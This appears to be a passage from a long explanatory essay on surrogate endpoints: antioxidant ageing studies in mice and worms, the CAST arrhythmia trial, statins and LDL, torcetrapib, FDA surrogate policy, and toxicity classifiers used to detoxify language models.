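Other laboratories have altered other antioxidant enzymes, and *A midlife crisis for the mitochondrial free radical theory of aging* (Stuart, Maddalena and colleagues, 2014) collects the results. It lists 15 comparisons between ordinary mice and mice with extra antioxidant enzymes or related proteins, and reports a significant gain in lifespan in only one. It also reports that markers of oxidative damage usually rose or fell as expected in such experiments. Most of the vitamin trials lacked this check. An ineffective dose therefore can't explain most of the null results in mice, although it may explain some of those in people.

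Mice do die early if they lose enough antioxidant protection. Those with no SOD2 die around birth. Those with no SOD1 live about 30% less than ordinary mice, according to *Beyond Diabetes*, a review of obesity and oxidative damage. Most of them die of liver cancer, which is rare in this strain, but they also lose muscle and develop eye and ear disease unusually young. They have far more oxidative damage in their tissues than any other mice with altered antioxidant enzymes. A great deal of oxidative damage can therefore shorten a mouse's life, but this doesn't show that reducing a normal amount would lengthen it.

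### Catalase in the mitochondria

Schriner and colleagues reported the only clear lifespan gain in Stuart and colleagues' list, in *Extension of murine life span by overexpression of catalase targeted to mitochondria* (2005). They engineered mice to make human catalase in the peroxisomes, the cell nucleus or the mitochondria. According to Science News' *Long Live the Mammals*, catalase in the nucleus did not affect lifespan and catalase in the peroxisomes affected it only modestly. With catalase in the mitochondria, median lifespan rose by about 5 months and maximum lifespan by about 5.5 months. These mice also produced less hydrogen peroxide, had less oxidative damage, and developed heart disease and cataracts later.

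This is the best evidence for the free radical theory in mammals, because the oxidant, the damage and the deaths all changed in the direction the theory predicts. It is also compatible with the results of Pérez and colleagues, whose mice had extra catalase in their peroxisomes. But the result has been hard to repeat. In *Old Mice Hard to Replicate*, Choi reports an explanation from Peter Rabinovitch, who led the original work: vets had begun to put down mice that developed skin disease and other ailments early in life, which confounded later comparisons of lifespan. Richard Miller, who studies ageing at the University of Michigan, suggested that the effect might depend on the mice's other genes. Stuart and colleagues note that the gain in lifespan apparently shrank when the researchers bred the animals to make their genetic background more uniform.

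Stuart and colleagues also object that researchers could detect the human catalase in only 10% to 50% of the cells in the mice's tissues. If damage inside each cell causes ageing, it is unclear why protecting a minority of cells should delay the ageing of the whole animal. Hydrogen peroxide moves between cells, so protected cells might have helped their neighbours, but nobody has established that they did.

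Senescent cells, which have permanently stopped dividing, build up in tissues with age. *Mitochondria-Targeted Catalase Does Not Suppress Development of Cellular Senescence during Aging*, published in 2024, reports that the extra catalase did not prevent this build-up in these mice, although it describes them as living 10% to 20% longer than ordinary ones.

### Worms that live longer with more oxidants

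The results hardest to reconcile with the theory come from *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long that has five *sod* genes and usually lives for less than three weeks in the laboratory. In *Deletion of the Mitochondrial Superoxide Dismutase sod-2 Extends Lifespan in Caenorhabditis elegans*, Van Raamsdonk and Hekimi (2009) deleted each gene in turn and measured lifespan in at least three trials of 80 worms. Deleting *sod-1*, *sod-3*, *sod-4* or *sod-5* made no difference. Worms without *sod-2*, the gene for the main mitochondrial superoxide dismutase, lived significantly longer, even though they had more oxidative damage to their proteins.

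The deletions did weaken the worms' defences. On plates containing paraquat, a weedkiller that makes cells produce superoxide, all the seven-day-old worms without *sod-1* died within a day or two. Worms lacking two or three of the *sod* genes also lived at least as long as ordinary worms, so the other genes were not simply compensating for the missing one.

The longer life might still have had nothing to do with oxidants. Worms without *sod-2* also use less oxygen, grow slowly and have fewer offspring, as do several other long-lived mutants with faulty mitochondria. In *A Mitochondrial Superoxide Signal Triggers Increased Longevity in Caenorhabditis elegans*, Yang and Hekimi (2010) addressed this by changing oxidant levels with chemicals as well as genes. They gave some worms a low dose of paraquat (0.1 millimolar) and others an antioxidant, N-acetyl-cysteine. The table shows mean lifespans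 in days for ordinary worms and three mutants.

| Worms | Untreated | With paraquat | With antioxidant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 18.4 | 29.0 | 20.2 |
| *nuo-6*, whose mitochondria make extra superoxide | 33.4 | 36.1 | 20.7 |
| *isp-1*, whose mitochondria make extra superoxide | 33.9 | 35.0 | 25.6 |
| *clk-1*, without extra superoxide | 20.7 | 36.8 | 23.0 |

Paraquat lengthened the lives of ordinary worms by 58% while increasing the oxidative damage to their proteins. It added little to the lifespans of *nuo-6* and *isp-1* worms, which were presumably getting the same benefit already. The antioxidant shortened the lives of *nuo-6* worms by 38% but did not harm ordinary worms, so it was probably not just poisonous. It also eliminated the extra lifespan of worms without *sod-2*. That suggests oxidants caused the gain, although Yang and Hekimi could not detect a significant rise in superoxide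 in mitochondria from those worms.

A researcher who judged these treatments by protein damage alone would have rejected paraquat, even though it made ordinary worms live 50% longer in this experiment.

### How an oxidant can act as a signal

Cells use oxidants to control proteins, although Harman's theory treats oxidants as waste that damages whatever it touches. Some proteins contain a cysteine, an amino acid with a sulphur atom that hydrogen peroxide readily oxidises. Oxidation changes the protein's shape or activity, and other enzymes can later reverse the oxidation, so the cysteine works as a switch. *Mitochondrial ROS and the Effectors of the Intrinsic Apoptotic Pathway* (Hekimi, Wang and Noë, 2016) gives the example of PTEN, a protein that restrains cell growth. Hydrogen peroxide turns PTEN off by making a cysteine in its active site, the part that carries out its chemical reaction,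 bond to another cysteine.

Branicky, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Stimulation of RAS-dependent ROS signaling extends longevity*, traced a chain of this kind in worms:

1. Paraquat, or the loss of *sod-2*, raises superoxide in the mitochondria.
2. Some superoxide gets out, probably through channels in the membrane, and SOD-1 in the cytoplasm converts it into hydrogen peroxide. Without SOD-1, neither paraquat nor the loss of *sod-2* lengthens life.
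3. Hydrogen peroxide oxidises one cysteine in RAS, a protein that relays growth signals. When the researchers replaced this cysteine with an amino acid that hydrogen peroxide cannot oxidise, paraquat lost most of its benefit.
4. The activity of more than half of the worm's genes changes. Genes for repairing DNA and for removing faulty proteins become more active, and genes for generating energy become less so.

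The worm may therefore live longer because a small rise in oxidants triggers more repair than the added oxidants require. The evidence for the early steps is good, but the last step is less certain. Worms with the unoxidisable form of RAS show much the same shift in gene activity without paraquat but have normal lifespans, so the shift alone can't lengthen life.

Some findings also differ between papers. Van Raamsdonk and Hekimi found that losing *sod-1* left lifespan unchanged, whereas Branicky and colleagues found that it shortened adult life. Hekimi and colleagues described paraquat's benefit as depending on SOD-3, but in the 2022 experiments it depended on SOD-1 instead. All this work comes from Hekimi's laboratory at McGill University, so differences in technique are less likely to explain the disagreements.

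### Why the dose matters

If oxidants both carry signals and do damage, the effect of changing their level depends on the starting level. Yang and Hekimi found that 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 millimolar paraquat all lengthened the lives of ordinary worms, with the largest gain at 0.1. Higher concentrations were severely harmful, so a graph of lifespan against dose is an upside-down U. Hekimi and colleagues suggest that the extra oxidants add useful signalling at low doses, and that damage outweighs this benefit as the dose rises. They also mention that paraquat may act mainly in one type of cell, or one part of the cell, that works best at a particular level of oxidants.

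If the curve is right, the same antioxidant should lengthen some worms' lives and shorten others'. Hekimi's group tested this with worms that lack all five *sod* genes. These worms have a normal lifespan, but even the lowest doses of paraquat shorten it, as one would expect if they are already past the top of the curve. Vitamin C lengthened their lives. It did not change the lifespan of ordinary worms, and Yang and Hekimi had found that it shortened the lives of *nuo-6* and *isp-1* worms.

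On such a curve, we can't tell whether a treatment that lowers oxidants helps unless we know the starting level. The selenium results in people follow a similar pattern. Selenium seemed to protect only men who began with low or moderate selenium levels, though nobody has shown that the reason is the same.

Signalling may also explain why oxidative damage increases with age in many species. Hekimi and colleagues propose that ageing causes other problems in cells, and that cells respond by making more oxidants to switch on repair. Older and sicker animals would then have more oxidants, as Harman's theory predicts, but lowering them would weaken the repair response without fixing the original problems.

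Van Raamsdonk and Hekimi cite a result that bears on the trial-level association between resistance to oxidants and length of life. Researchers silenced worm genes one at a time and found 608 genes whose silencing made the worms more resistant to paraquat. Silencing only 84 of these genes (14%) also lengthened life. The association could still be positive if silencing a random gene lengthens life less than 14% of the time, but paraquat resistance would be a poor guide for choosing a treatment.

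The longer-lived worms are exceptions. Shields, Traa and Van Raamsdonk (2021), in *Beneficial and Detrimental Effects of Reactive Oxygen Species on Lifespan*, reviewed experiments in many species and found that raising oxidants generally shortens life and lowering them generally lengthens it. Badwan, Bailey and Harper (2023), in *Do Antioxidants Extend Longevity in Invertebrate and Vertebrate Animals?*, found the same pattern in invertebrates and some fish, but not in birds and mammals. They add that most genetic experiments test only one change in the amount of an enzyme, so researchers may have missed the amount that works. The curve in worms makes this a reasonable objection to the null results in mice too.

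### Vitamins and exercise in people

Exercise temporarily raises oxidant production in mitochondria. It also improves the body's response to insulin, which protects against type 2 diabetes. In *Antioxidants prevent health-promoting effects of physical exercise in humans* (2009), Ristow and colleagues asked whether the oxidants help cause this benefit. They tested the effect of taking 1,000 mg of vitamin C and 400 IU of vitamin E a day in 39 healthy young men, 19 of them previously untrained. To measure insulin sensitivity, they infused insulin and recorded how much glucose they had to add to keep blood sugar steady. The more glucose a man needs, the better he is responding to insulin.

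The review *Impact of Oxidative Stress on Exercising Skeletal Muscle* reports that exercise improved insulin sensitivity only in men who did not take the vitamins. Exercise also increased the men's production of antioxidant enzymes, including SOD1 and SOD2, and the vitamins blocked this too. The result resembles the one in worms, in which a brief rise in oxidants prompted the body to strengthen its defences and an antioxidant prevented this. The dose of vitamin E was the same as in SELECT, the large prostate cancer trial.

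Other researchers have not consistently found this. In *Effect of antioxidant supplementation on insulin sensitivity*, Yfanti, Nielsen and colleagues randomly assigned 21 healthy young men to antioxidants or a placebo during endurance training, and insulin sensitivity improved about equally in both groups. Both experiments had only about ten men in each group, so chance could explain much of either result. The Linus Pauling Institute at Oregon State University accepted Ristow and colleagues' data but thought they had overstated their findings, because not all the benefits of exercise depend on insulin. A later review, *Antioxidants and Exercise Performance* (Higgins, Izadi and Kaviani, 2020), still concludes that supplements may impair the body's adaptation to training. Insulin sensitivity is itself a proxy measure, and neither experiment lasted long enough for researchers to see whether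 anyone developed diabetes.

### Place, timing and other actions of a compound

Oxidants in different parts of the same cell can have opposite effects. In *clk-1* worms, deleting *sod-2*, the main mitochondrial *sod* gene, greatly lengthens life, but *Mitochondrial and Cytoplasmic ROS Have Opposing Effects on Lifespan* reports that deleting either of the cytoplasmic *sod* genes shortens it. A vitamin pill does not target one compartment, and a blood test for damaged fats can't show which compartment the damage came from. The catalase mice lived longer with fewer oxidants in their mitochondria, which seems to conflict with the worm results. But catalase removes hydrogen peroxide, while the loss of *sod-2* raises superoxide. Mice may also already have more oxidants than is best for lifespan, and worms fewer. Nobody has tested the full range of doses in mice, which would settle this.

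Paraquat lengthened worms' lives whether they received it only as adults or only during development, so early treatment wasn't necessary. The evidence on timing is weaker in mice. Badwan and colleagues describe an experiment in which a mixture of antioxidants lengthened the lives of mice that started it young, but doubt the result because median lifespan varied so much among the untreated mice. Enzymes added by genetic engineering are present from before birth, whereas participants in the large supplement trials were in their sixties on average. A null result in older people therefore doesn't rule out a benefit from starting earlier.

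Compounds can also lengthen life for reasons unrelated to oxidants. N-acetyl-cysteine lengthened the lives of male mice but not females, and Badwan and colleagues suspect this was because the males ate less of the treated food. Mice often live longer when they eat less. The Interventions Testing Program, run by the US National Institute on Aging, tests compounds in genetically varied mice at three laboratories. Stuart and colleagues report that it found no benefit from vitamin E or resveratrol, an antioxidant found in grapes. It did find that nordihydroguaiaretic acid, an antioxidant from the creosote bush, lengthened the lives of male mice but not females. That compound also blocks an enzyme involved in inflammation, so this result does not show that lowering oxidants helped. To find out, researchers would need to compare it with a compound that blocks the same enzyme without acting as an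 antioxidant, and measure oxidative damage in both groups.

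## Heart-rhythm and cholesterol drugs

In most of the vitamin trials, researchers never checked whether the pills had lowered oxidative damage. Researchers testing heart drugs have more often recorded both the measure and the outcome. Drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack turned out to kill patients. But lowering LDL cholesterol has prevented heart attacks in many large trials, though not with every drug that lowers it.

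### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

People who survive a heart attack often have ventricular premature beats, extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers before the next normal beat is due. Survivors with many of these beats are more likely to die suddenly, typically because the lower chambers develop a fast, chaotic rhythm that pumps no blood. Doctors therefore prescribed drugs that suppress premature beats, but they had no verified evidence that this prevented sudden deaths, according to the *JCS/JHRS 2020 Guideline on Pharmacotherapy of Cardiac Arrhythmias*.

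The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) was meant to provide that evidence. It began in June 1987 at 27 centres, according to Veeva's registry entry, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*. The patients had survived a heart attack, had at least six premature beats an hour, and had mild symptoms or none. Before randomisation, they tried one or more of three drugs (encainide, flecainide and moricizine) while a portable recorder counted their premature beats. A drug passed if it cut premature beats by 80%, or short runs of rapid beats by 90%. A drug passed for 1,727 of the first 2,309 patients (75%), according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989). Only these patients entered the randomised phase, in which they received an active drug or a placebo.

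The researchers therefore knew that the drugs lowered the measure in the people who went on to take them. This should also have favoured the drugs, since it left out everyone in whom they didn't work. But in April 1989 the organisers stopped encainide and flecainide because too many patients taking them had died. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991) gives the final totals, after an average of ten months:

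| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other deaths from heart disease | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The trial continued with moricizine alone until August 1991, when the organisers stopped that drug too. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (2010) reports excess deaths in the first 14 days of treatment and no benefit later. In the long-term phase, 49 patients on moricizine and 42 on placebo died or had a cardiac arrest because of arrhythmia, a difference that chance could easily explain.

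Patients whose premature beats were easy to suppress had about 40% fewer deaths and cardiac arrests from arrhythmia than patients whose beats were hard to suppress. Easily suppressed beats are probably a sign of a healthier heart, because the difference shrank only a little when the researchers adjusted for the patients' other characteristics, and the randomised comparison had already shown that the drugs did harm. Without a placebo group, doctors might well have credited the drugs for the difference.

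### How the drugs probably caused deaths

The leading explanation involves ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle. Greenberg, Dwyer and colleagues (1995), in *Interaction of ischaemia and encainide/flecainide treatment*, used the CAST data to count how many patients had new or worsening angina (chest pain from ischaemia), another heart attack or a sudden death. The totals were almost the same, 131 on the drugs and 129 on placebo, but 55 of these events were fatal on the drugs and 17 on placebo. The drugs apparently made an episode of ischaemia about three times as likely to kill, without making episodes more common.

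The matching totals could be a coincidence, since Greenberg and colleagues inferred that the sudden deaths began with ischaemia and could not observe it. But other evidence also suggests that ischaemia makes these drugs more dangerous. *The Clinical Safety and Efficacy of Sodium Channel Blocker Therapy* reports that the drugs multiplied the risk of death by 8.7 after non-Q-wave heart attacks, which tend to leave more living muscle exposed to further ischaemia, and by 1.7 after Q-wave heart attacks. In dog experiments reviewed in *Narrow therapeutic index drugs*, flecainide caused dangerous rhythms at ordinary treatment concentrations if the heart was short of blood at the time, but in dogs with healed heart attacks this took a concentration about 20 times higher.

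In *Proarrhythmic Response to Sodium Channel Blockade* (1991), Starmer, Lastra and colleagues used a computer model to show how one action of a drug could both suppress premature beats and make them deadlier. A heart muscle cell fires when sodium rushes in through channels in its membrane, and encainide and flecainide block those channels. After firing, each cell needs a moment to recover. Because a heartbeat spreads as a wave, the cells it reaches first recover first. If a premature beat starts at exactly the wrong moment, it can spread only towards the recovered cells. It may then travel in a loop and keep re-exciting the muscle.

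In a simulated strand of heart cells without any drug, a premature beat could do this only during a window of 6 milliseconds, which opened 338 milliseconds after the last normal beat. A drug that was slow to leave the channels had two effects:

- It opened the window 341 milliseconds later. Cells took longer to recover, so many early beats could not start at all, which is why the recorder counts fewer of them.
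- It widened the window to 38 milliseconds, so a premature beat that did start was more likely to fall inside it.

Changing the model cells to imitate ischaemia also widened the window, to as much as 14 milliseconds without any drug. Starmer and colleagues concluded that better suppression makes the remaining beats more dangerous. This fits another finding from CAST, that patients with more premature beats were more likely to die if they were taking the drugs but not if they were taking placebo. With only 26 deaths on placebo, though, the researchers could have missed a relationship there. The model explains moricizine less well. That drug leaves the channels within about a second, compared with 15 to 20 seconds for the other two, so it should have been much safer, but it caused early deaths.

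CAST does not settle whether premature beats themselves cause sudden death. They may only be a sign of a damaged heart, or suppressing them may have a small benefit that the drugs' other effects outweighed. Amiodarone, which acts on several kinds of ion channel, suppressed arrhythmias well in a trial in people with heart failure. Within two years, 15% of the patients taking it had died suddenly, compared with 19% on placebo. That difference is compatible with a modest benefit or with none.

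The failure is also specific to certain patients. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, accepts the warning against giving flecainide to people with a previous heart attack and a weakened heart, but argues that doctors went beyond the evidence when they extended the warning to heart conditions that CAST never studied.

### LDL cholesterol and statins

LDL particles carry cholesterol through the blood and can lodge in artery walls, where they help form the deposits that cause heart attacks and many strokes. Statins slow the liver's production of cholesterol. Liver cells compensate by making more LDL receptors, which pull LDL out of the blood.

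*Efficacy and safety of more intensive lowering of LDL cholesterol* (Cholesterol Treatment Trialists' Collaboration, 2010) pooled individual patient data from 26 large statin trials. The main outcome was a first major vascular event, meaning a heart attack, a stroke, a death from coronary heart disease, or a procedure to open or bypass a coronary artery. The comparison group took no statin in 21 trials and a weaker statin regimen in the other five.

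| Comparison | People | Extra fall in LDL (mmol/L) | Events per year, statin or stronger regimen | Events per year, comparison group | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statin against no statin | 129,526 | 1.07 | 2.8% | 3.6% | 22% |
| Stronger against weaker regimen | 39,612 | 0.51 | 4.5% | 5.3% | 15% |

Across all 26 trials, each 1 mmol/L (about 39 mg/dL) fall in LDL cholesterol reduced major vascular events by 22% (95% confidence interval 20% to 24%) and deaths from any cause by 10% (7% to 13%). Statins had no significant effect on cancer or on deaths from nonvascular causes. The reductions multiply, so a fall of $d$ mmol/L multiplies the risk of a major vascular event by about $0.78^d$. A fall of 2 mmol/L would cut that risk by 39%, and 3 mmol/L by 53%. The pooled data showed no level below which a further fall stopped helping, although few people in these trials reached very low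 levels.

Trials with a larger fall in LDL had a larger fall in events, a trial-level association that complete tumour response lacked in breast cancer. In a Scandinavian trial that lowered LDL by 1.77 mmol/L, the yearly event rate was 5.4% with the statin and 8.2% without. In an Italian trial that lowered it by only 0.35 mmol/L, the rates were 5.4% and 6.1%. After the Collaboration adjusted for LDL, the trials without a statin in the comparison group differed from one another no more than expected by chance.

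People on kidney dialysis and people with heart failure may be exceptions. In one dialysis trial, a statin lowered LDL by 0.99 mmol/L, but the event rates in the two groups were 8.1% and 8.3%. In a heart failure trial, both rates were 2.2%. These patients may often die of causes that have little to do with LDL. The results could also be due to chance, so they are weak evidence that LDL fails as a surrogate in such people.

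### Why it helps to compare different treatments

The statin trials are stronger evidence than the older finding that people with high LDL have more heart attacks, but they leave open whether the fall in LDL causes the benefit. A higher dose of a statin lowers LDL further and also increases any other effects the drug has. If statins protected arteries by reducing inflammation, for example, the trials with the largest falls in LDL could still show the largest benefits.

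To separate these explanations, researchers need treatments that lower LDL in other ways. Suppose treatment $i$ lowers LDL by $d_i$ and multiplies the event rate by $RR_i$. We can write

$$\log RR_i = -\beta d_i + \gamma_i,$$

where $\beta$ is the benefit per unit of LDL and $\gamma_i$ is the sum of everything else the treatment does to the risk. The benefit per mmol/L in a trial is then $\beta - \gamma_i/d_i$. If several treatments have the same benefit per mmol/L, either their other effects are small or each treatment happens to have other effects in the same proportion to its effect on LDL. The second possibility is plausible for different doses of one drug but would be a strange coincidence for a drug, a diet and an operation.

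Silverman and colleagues made this comparison in 2016 with a meta-regression, a method that fits a line through the results of many trials. Newswise's *Study Compares CV Risk Reduction of Statin vs Nonstatin Therapies* describes their data as 49 trials of nine treatments, with 312,175 participants and 39,645 major vascular events. Four of the treatments were neither statins nor closely related to them, but also led the liver to make more LDL receptors:

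- diet
- ezetimibe, a drug that reduces the absorption of cholesterol from the gut
- bile acid sequestrants, which make the liver use up cholesterol to replace lost bile acids
- ileal bypass, an operation that takes part of the small intestine out of use

Healio's *Statins, nonstatin LDL-lowering therapies associated with similar CV benefit* (2016) reports that each 1 mmol/L fall in LDL cholesterol went with a 23% lower risk in the statin trials (95% confidence interval 16% to 29%) and a 25% lower risk in the trials of four other treatments (14% to 34%). Benefits unique to statins therefore can't explain most of their effect. However, all five treatments work through LDL receptors, so the similar results can't rule out some further benefit of having more receptors.

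*Low-density lipoproteins cause atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease*, a consensus statement from the European Atherosclerosis Society, weighs the trials together with genetic evidence from Mendelian randomisation studies, which compare people who inherited gene variants that raise or lower LDL. Which variants a person inherits is largely random, so the comparison resembles a trial that starts at conception.

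For the remaining treatments, Silverman and colleagues used the fall in LDL to predict the change in risk and compared it with what happened:

| Treatment | Predicted change in risk | Observed change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Niacin | −9% | −6% | −11% to −1% |
| Fibrates | −6% | −12% | −17% to −8% |
| CETP inhibitors | −10% | +1% | −6% to +9% |
| PCSK9 inhibitors | −39% | −51% | −66% to −29% |

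The prediction is compatible with the results for niacin and for PCSK9 inhibitors, which help LDL receptors last longer. The large outcome trials of PCSK9 inhibitors had not finished in 2016, so the estimate for them is rough. Fibrates, which also lower other blood fats, gave more benefit than their effect on LDL predicted, and CETP inhibitors gave far less.

### Torcetrapib

CETP is a protein that moves cholesterol out of HDL particles and into others, including LDL. People with more HDL ("good" cholesterol) have fewer heart attacks, so a drug that blocked CETP seemed promising both for raising HDL and for lowering LDL. In a trial called ILLUMINATE, 15,067 people at high risk of heart disease took the statin atorvastatin, and half of them also took torcetrapib, a CETP blocker. After a year, torcetrapib had raised HDL by 72% and lowered LDL by 25%, as its developers had hoped.

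The organisers planned to follow the patients for four and a half years but stopped in December 2006, after a median of 550 days. The American College of Cardiology's *Investigation of Lipid Level Management to Understand its Impact in Atherosclerotic Events* (2010) reports major cardiovascular events in 6.2% of patients on torcetrapib and 5.0% of the others, a 25% increase in the rate. Among patients on torcetrapib, 1.2% died, compared with 0.8% of the others. An earlier study had found that torcetrapib changed cholesterol as expected but had no effect on the progress of artery disease. From pictures of the arteries, researchers would therefore have expected the drug to be ineffective, but not harmful.

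We can estimate how large torcetrapib's other effects must have been. LDL fell by about 0.58 mmol/L more than in the comparison group. Judging by the statin trials, this should eventually reduce events by about 13% ($0.78^{0.58} \approx 0.87$), with about half that benefit in the first year. Events instead rose by 25%, so the other effects must have raised the risk by a third to a half. This assumes that lowering LDL by blocking CETP helps as much as lowering it with a statin, which nobody had established.

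One such effect was on blood pressure. *The Off-Target Effects of Torcetrapib* describes an average rise of 4.5 mm Hg in systolic pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading). It also describes higher levels of aldosterone, a hormone that makes the kidneys hold on to sodium and excrete potassium, which tends to raise blood pressure. Patients on torcetrapib did have more sodium and less potassium in their blood. Rader (2007) thought these changes probably contributed to the heart attacks and strokes, and that a CETP inhibitor without these effects might still be useful. Torcetrapib therefore improved one surrogate while worsening blood pressure, which is itself a well-supported surrogate.

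Higher blood pressure doesn't fully explain the deaths. Of the patients whose systolic pressure rose by more than 2.5 mm Hg, 0.9% died, compared with 1.5% of those with a smaller rise or none. Deaths were more common among patients whose potassium fell further, which suggests that aldosterone did harm other than by raising blood pressure. Both comparisons are weak because they sort patients by how they reacted to the drug, and healthier patients may react differently. Deaths from non-cardiovascular causes also doubled, from 20 to 40. Neither blood pressure nor aldosterone readily accounts for that increase, so blocking CETP may itself be harmful.

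A fall in LDL is therefore good evidence that a new drug is beneficial if the drug works through LDL receptors, but much weaker evidence if it works in another way. Even a drug very similar to a statin could have an unexpected side effect, but the record of similar treatments makes a large one less likely.

### How regulators use surrogates

Drug regulators accept surrogates mainly because they give results quickly. The best example is probably HIV viral load, the amount of the virus's genetic material in the blood. Without treatment, people with HIV typically take years to develop AIDS, but effective drugs lower viral load within weeks. The drugs stop the virus from copying itself, so viral load closely reflects both the drugs' action and the cause of the disease. If regulators had required death counts for every new drug combination, many patients would have died before the drugs were approved.

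The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) created its accelerated approval route in 1992, during the HIV/AIDS epidemic. *Proxy Praxis* (2025), an essay from the Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants faster trials, explains that drugs can take this route on the basis of a "reasonably likely" surrogate if further trials follow. Surrogates are now routine, and a Health News Review article quoted by the statistician Gelman cites an FDA figure that 45% of new drugs approved between 2010 and 2012 were approved on the basis of one.

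Speed also affects which drugs companies try to develop. The Institute for Progress cites a 2015 study comparing blood cancers, where the FDA relied on surrogates for 92% of approvals, with solid tumours, where it did so for 53%. Blood cancers attracted 112% more private research money, and the study linked the difference to shorter trials. A surrogate that works can therefore lead companies to attempt treatments they otherwise would not have.

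Bad surrogates also cause problems. In 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab for Alzheimer's disease because it cleared amyloid plaques from the brain, although large trials of other treatments had shown that clearing amyloid did not reliably slow mental decline. The drug had a list price of $56,000 a year. Three of the agency's advisers resigned, and the manufacturer later withdrew the drug. A surrogate may also work in one disease and not in another. The time until a tumour grows or spreads predicts survival well in advanced colorectal cancer but poorly in breast cancer. The FDA used this measure to approve bevacizumab for breast cancer and later revoked the approval.

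The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 requires the FDA to publish a table of the surrogates it accepts. The table largely reflects past decisions, which the agency often made one drug at a time. The Institute for Progress cites a 2024 review of 37 surrogate markers used in trials for chronic diseases other than cancer. For 22 of them, the reviewers found no published meta-analysis of whether a treatment's effect on the marker predicts its effect on patients. Only 3 of the other 15 had consistently strong associations between the two effects. A surrogate without a meta-analysis may still be valid, but regulators lack the kind of evidence for it that supports using LDL.

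The same law set up a public process for qualifying new surrogates, with a much higher standard. The FDA now wants evidence of a trial-level association. In 2013, researchers began assembling that evidence for bone density as a surrogate in osteoporosis trials, using trials that others had already run. The FDA qualified bone density on 19 December 2025.

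## Toxicity scores in language models

Developers of language models adopted toxicity scores, which estimate how abusive a text is, on much less evidence than the FDA wanted for bone density. The best-known scores come from Perspective API, a free online service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study the service, and argues that Jigsaw's reputation made it credible before anyone had validated it. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day, but datasets and models that the service helped to shape will remain in use.

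### How a classifier learns to score toxicity

Jigsaw counts a comment as toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to drive people out of a discussion. To train a classifier, a company pays people to read online comments and say whether each one is toxic. The raters often disagree. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, therefore trained a classifier on the fraction of raters who had called each comment toxic. If that fraction is $f$ and the classifier's score is $s$, training minimises

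$$-f\log s-(1-f)\log(1-s),$$

which is smallest when $s=f$. A score of 0.9 from a well-trained classifier of this kind means that about nine in ten raters would call the text toxic. It does not mean that the text is more harmful than one scoring 0.6. A mild insult that everyone recognises can score higher than a veiled threat that only some raters understand.

Perspective's scores are harder to interpret. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw scaled them against a collection of comments that was half toxic, unlike any real forum. Jigsaw's instructions also let raters mark a comment as toxic just for being rude, even if it wouldn't drive anyone away. Toxic comments may not drive people away, since toxic conversations on Twitter tended to attract more replies than civil ones.

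Developers use toxicity scores at several stages:

- Before training, they remove high-scoring documents from the text the model will learn from.
- While the model is writing, they generate several replies and keep the one with the lowest score, or adjust the model's activations to make toxic words less likely.
- After the initial training, they have the model write several replies to the same prompt, use the scores to pick a better and a worse one, and train the model to prefer the better one.

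### Human ratings after detoxification

Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind checked whether people agreed that a model with lower scores was less toxic. They trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters, small by today's standards, on text from the web. They trained other versions after removing documents that Perspective scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. The strictest filter removed 78% of the documents. In some tests they also filtered the model's output with their own classifier, generating up to four continuations of a prompt and keeping one with a low score.

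For the automatic test, they gave each version the openings of up to 100,000 web texts and generated 25 continuations of each opening. The table shows the share of openings for which Perspective scored at least one continuation above 0.5. PPLM steers the model's activations away from toxicity.

| Version | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 44% | 87% |
| Standard, steered with PPLM | 25% | 76% |
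| Strictest filter on training data | 17% | 41% |
| Standard, with filtered output | 5% | 31% |
| Strictest data filter and filtered output | 1% | 8% |

The human test used 300 continuations from each version. At least three people from a pool of 49 rated each continuation. High-scoring continuations had become rare, so the researchers sampled them more often and weighted the results to compensate. Welbl and colleagues found that detoxification lowered the human toxicity ratings too, roughly in step with the automatic scores.

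High scores became less reliable, however. When the strongly detoxified versions produced continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75, people judged most of them harmless. With the strictest data filter, 30.2% of the continuations scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

This can happen even if the classifier is as accurate as before. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it flags 80% of toxic replies and 1% of harmless ones. If 1,000 of 10,000 replies are toxic, it flags 800 of them and 90 harmless ones, so 90% of the flags are correct. If detoxification reduces the toxic replies to 50, the classifier flags 40 of them and about 100 harmless ones. The flag count has fallen by 84% and the number of toxic replies by 95%, so the count understates the improvement. But 71% of the remaining flags are wrong, and a developer who keeps lowering the count will mostly be removing harmless text.

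The human ratings are a proxy measure too. Agreement between raters was only moderate (0.48 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Their instructions did not make clear whether sarcasm, or quoting an insult to reject it, counts as toxic.

### The cost to minority groups

Detoxification can also make a model worse in ways that a toxicity score doesn't capture. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested for this in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, after detoxifying it in four ways: further training on non-toxic comments, PPLM, filtering the output, and GeDi, which combines the model's word probabilities with those of a smaller model. They measured perplexity on tweets that Perspective had scored as non-toxic. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among 20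 equally likely ones, so lower is better.

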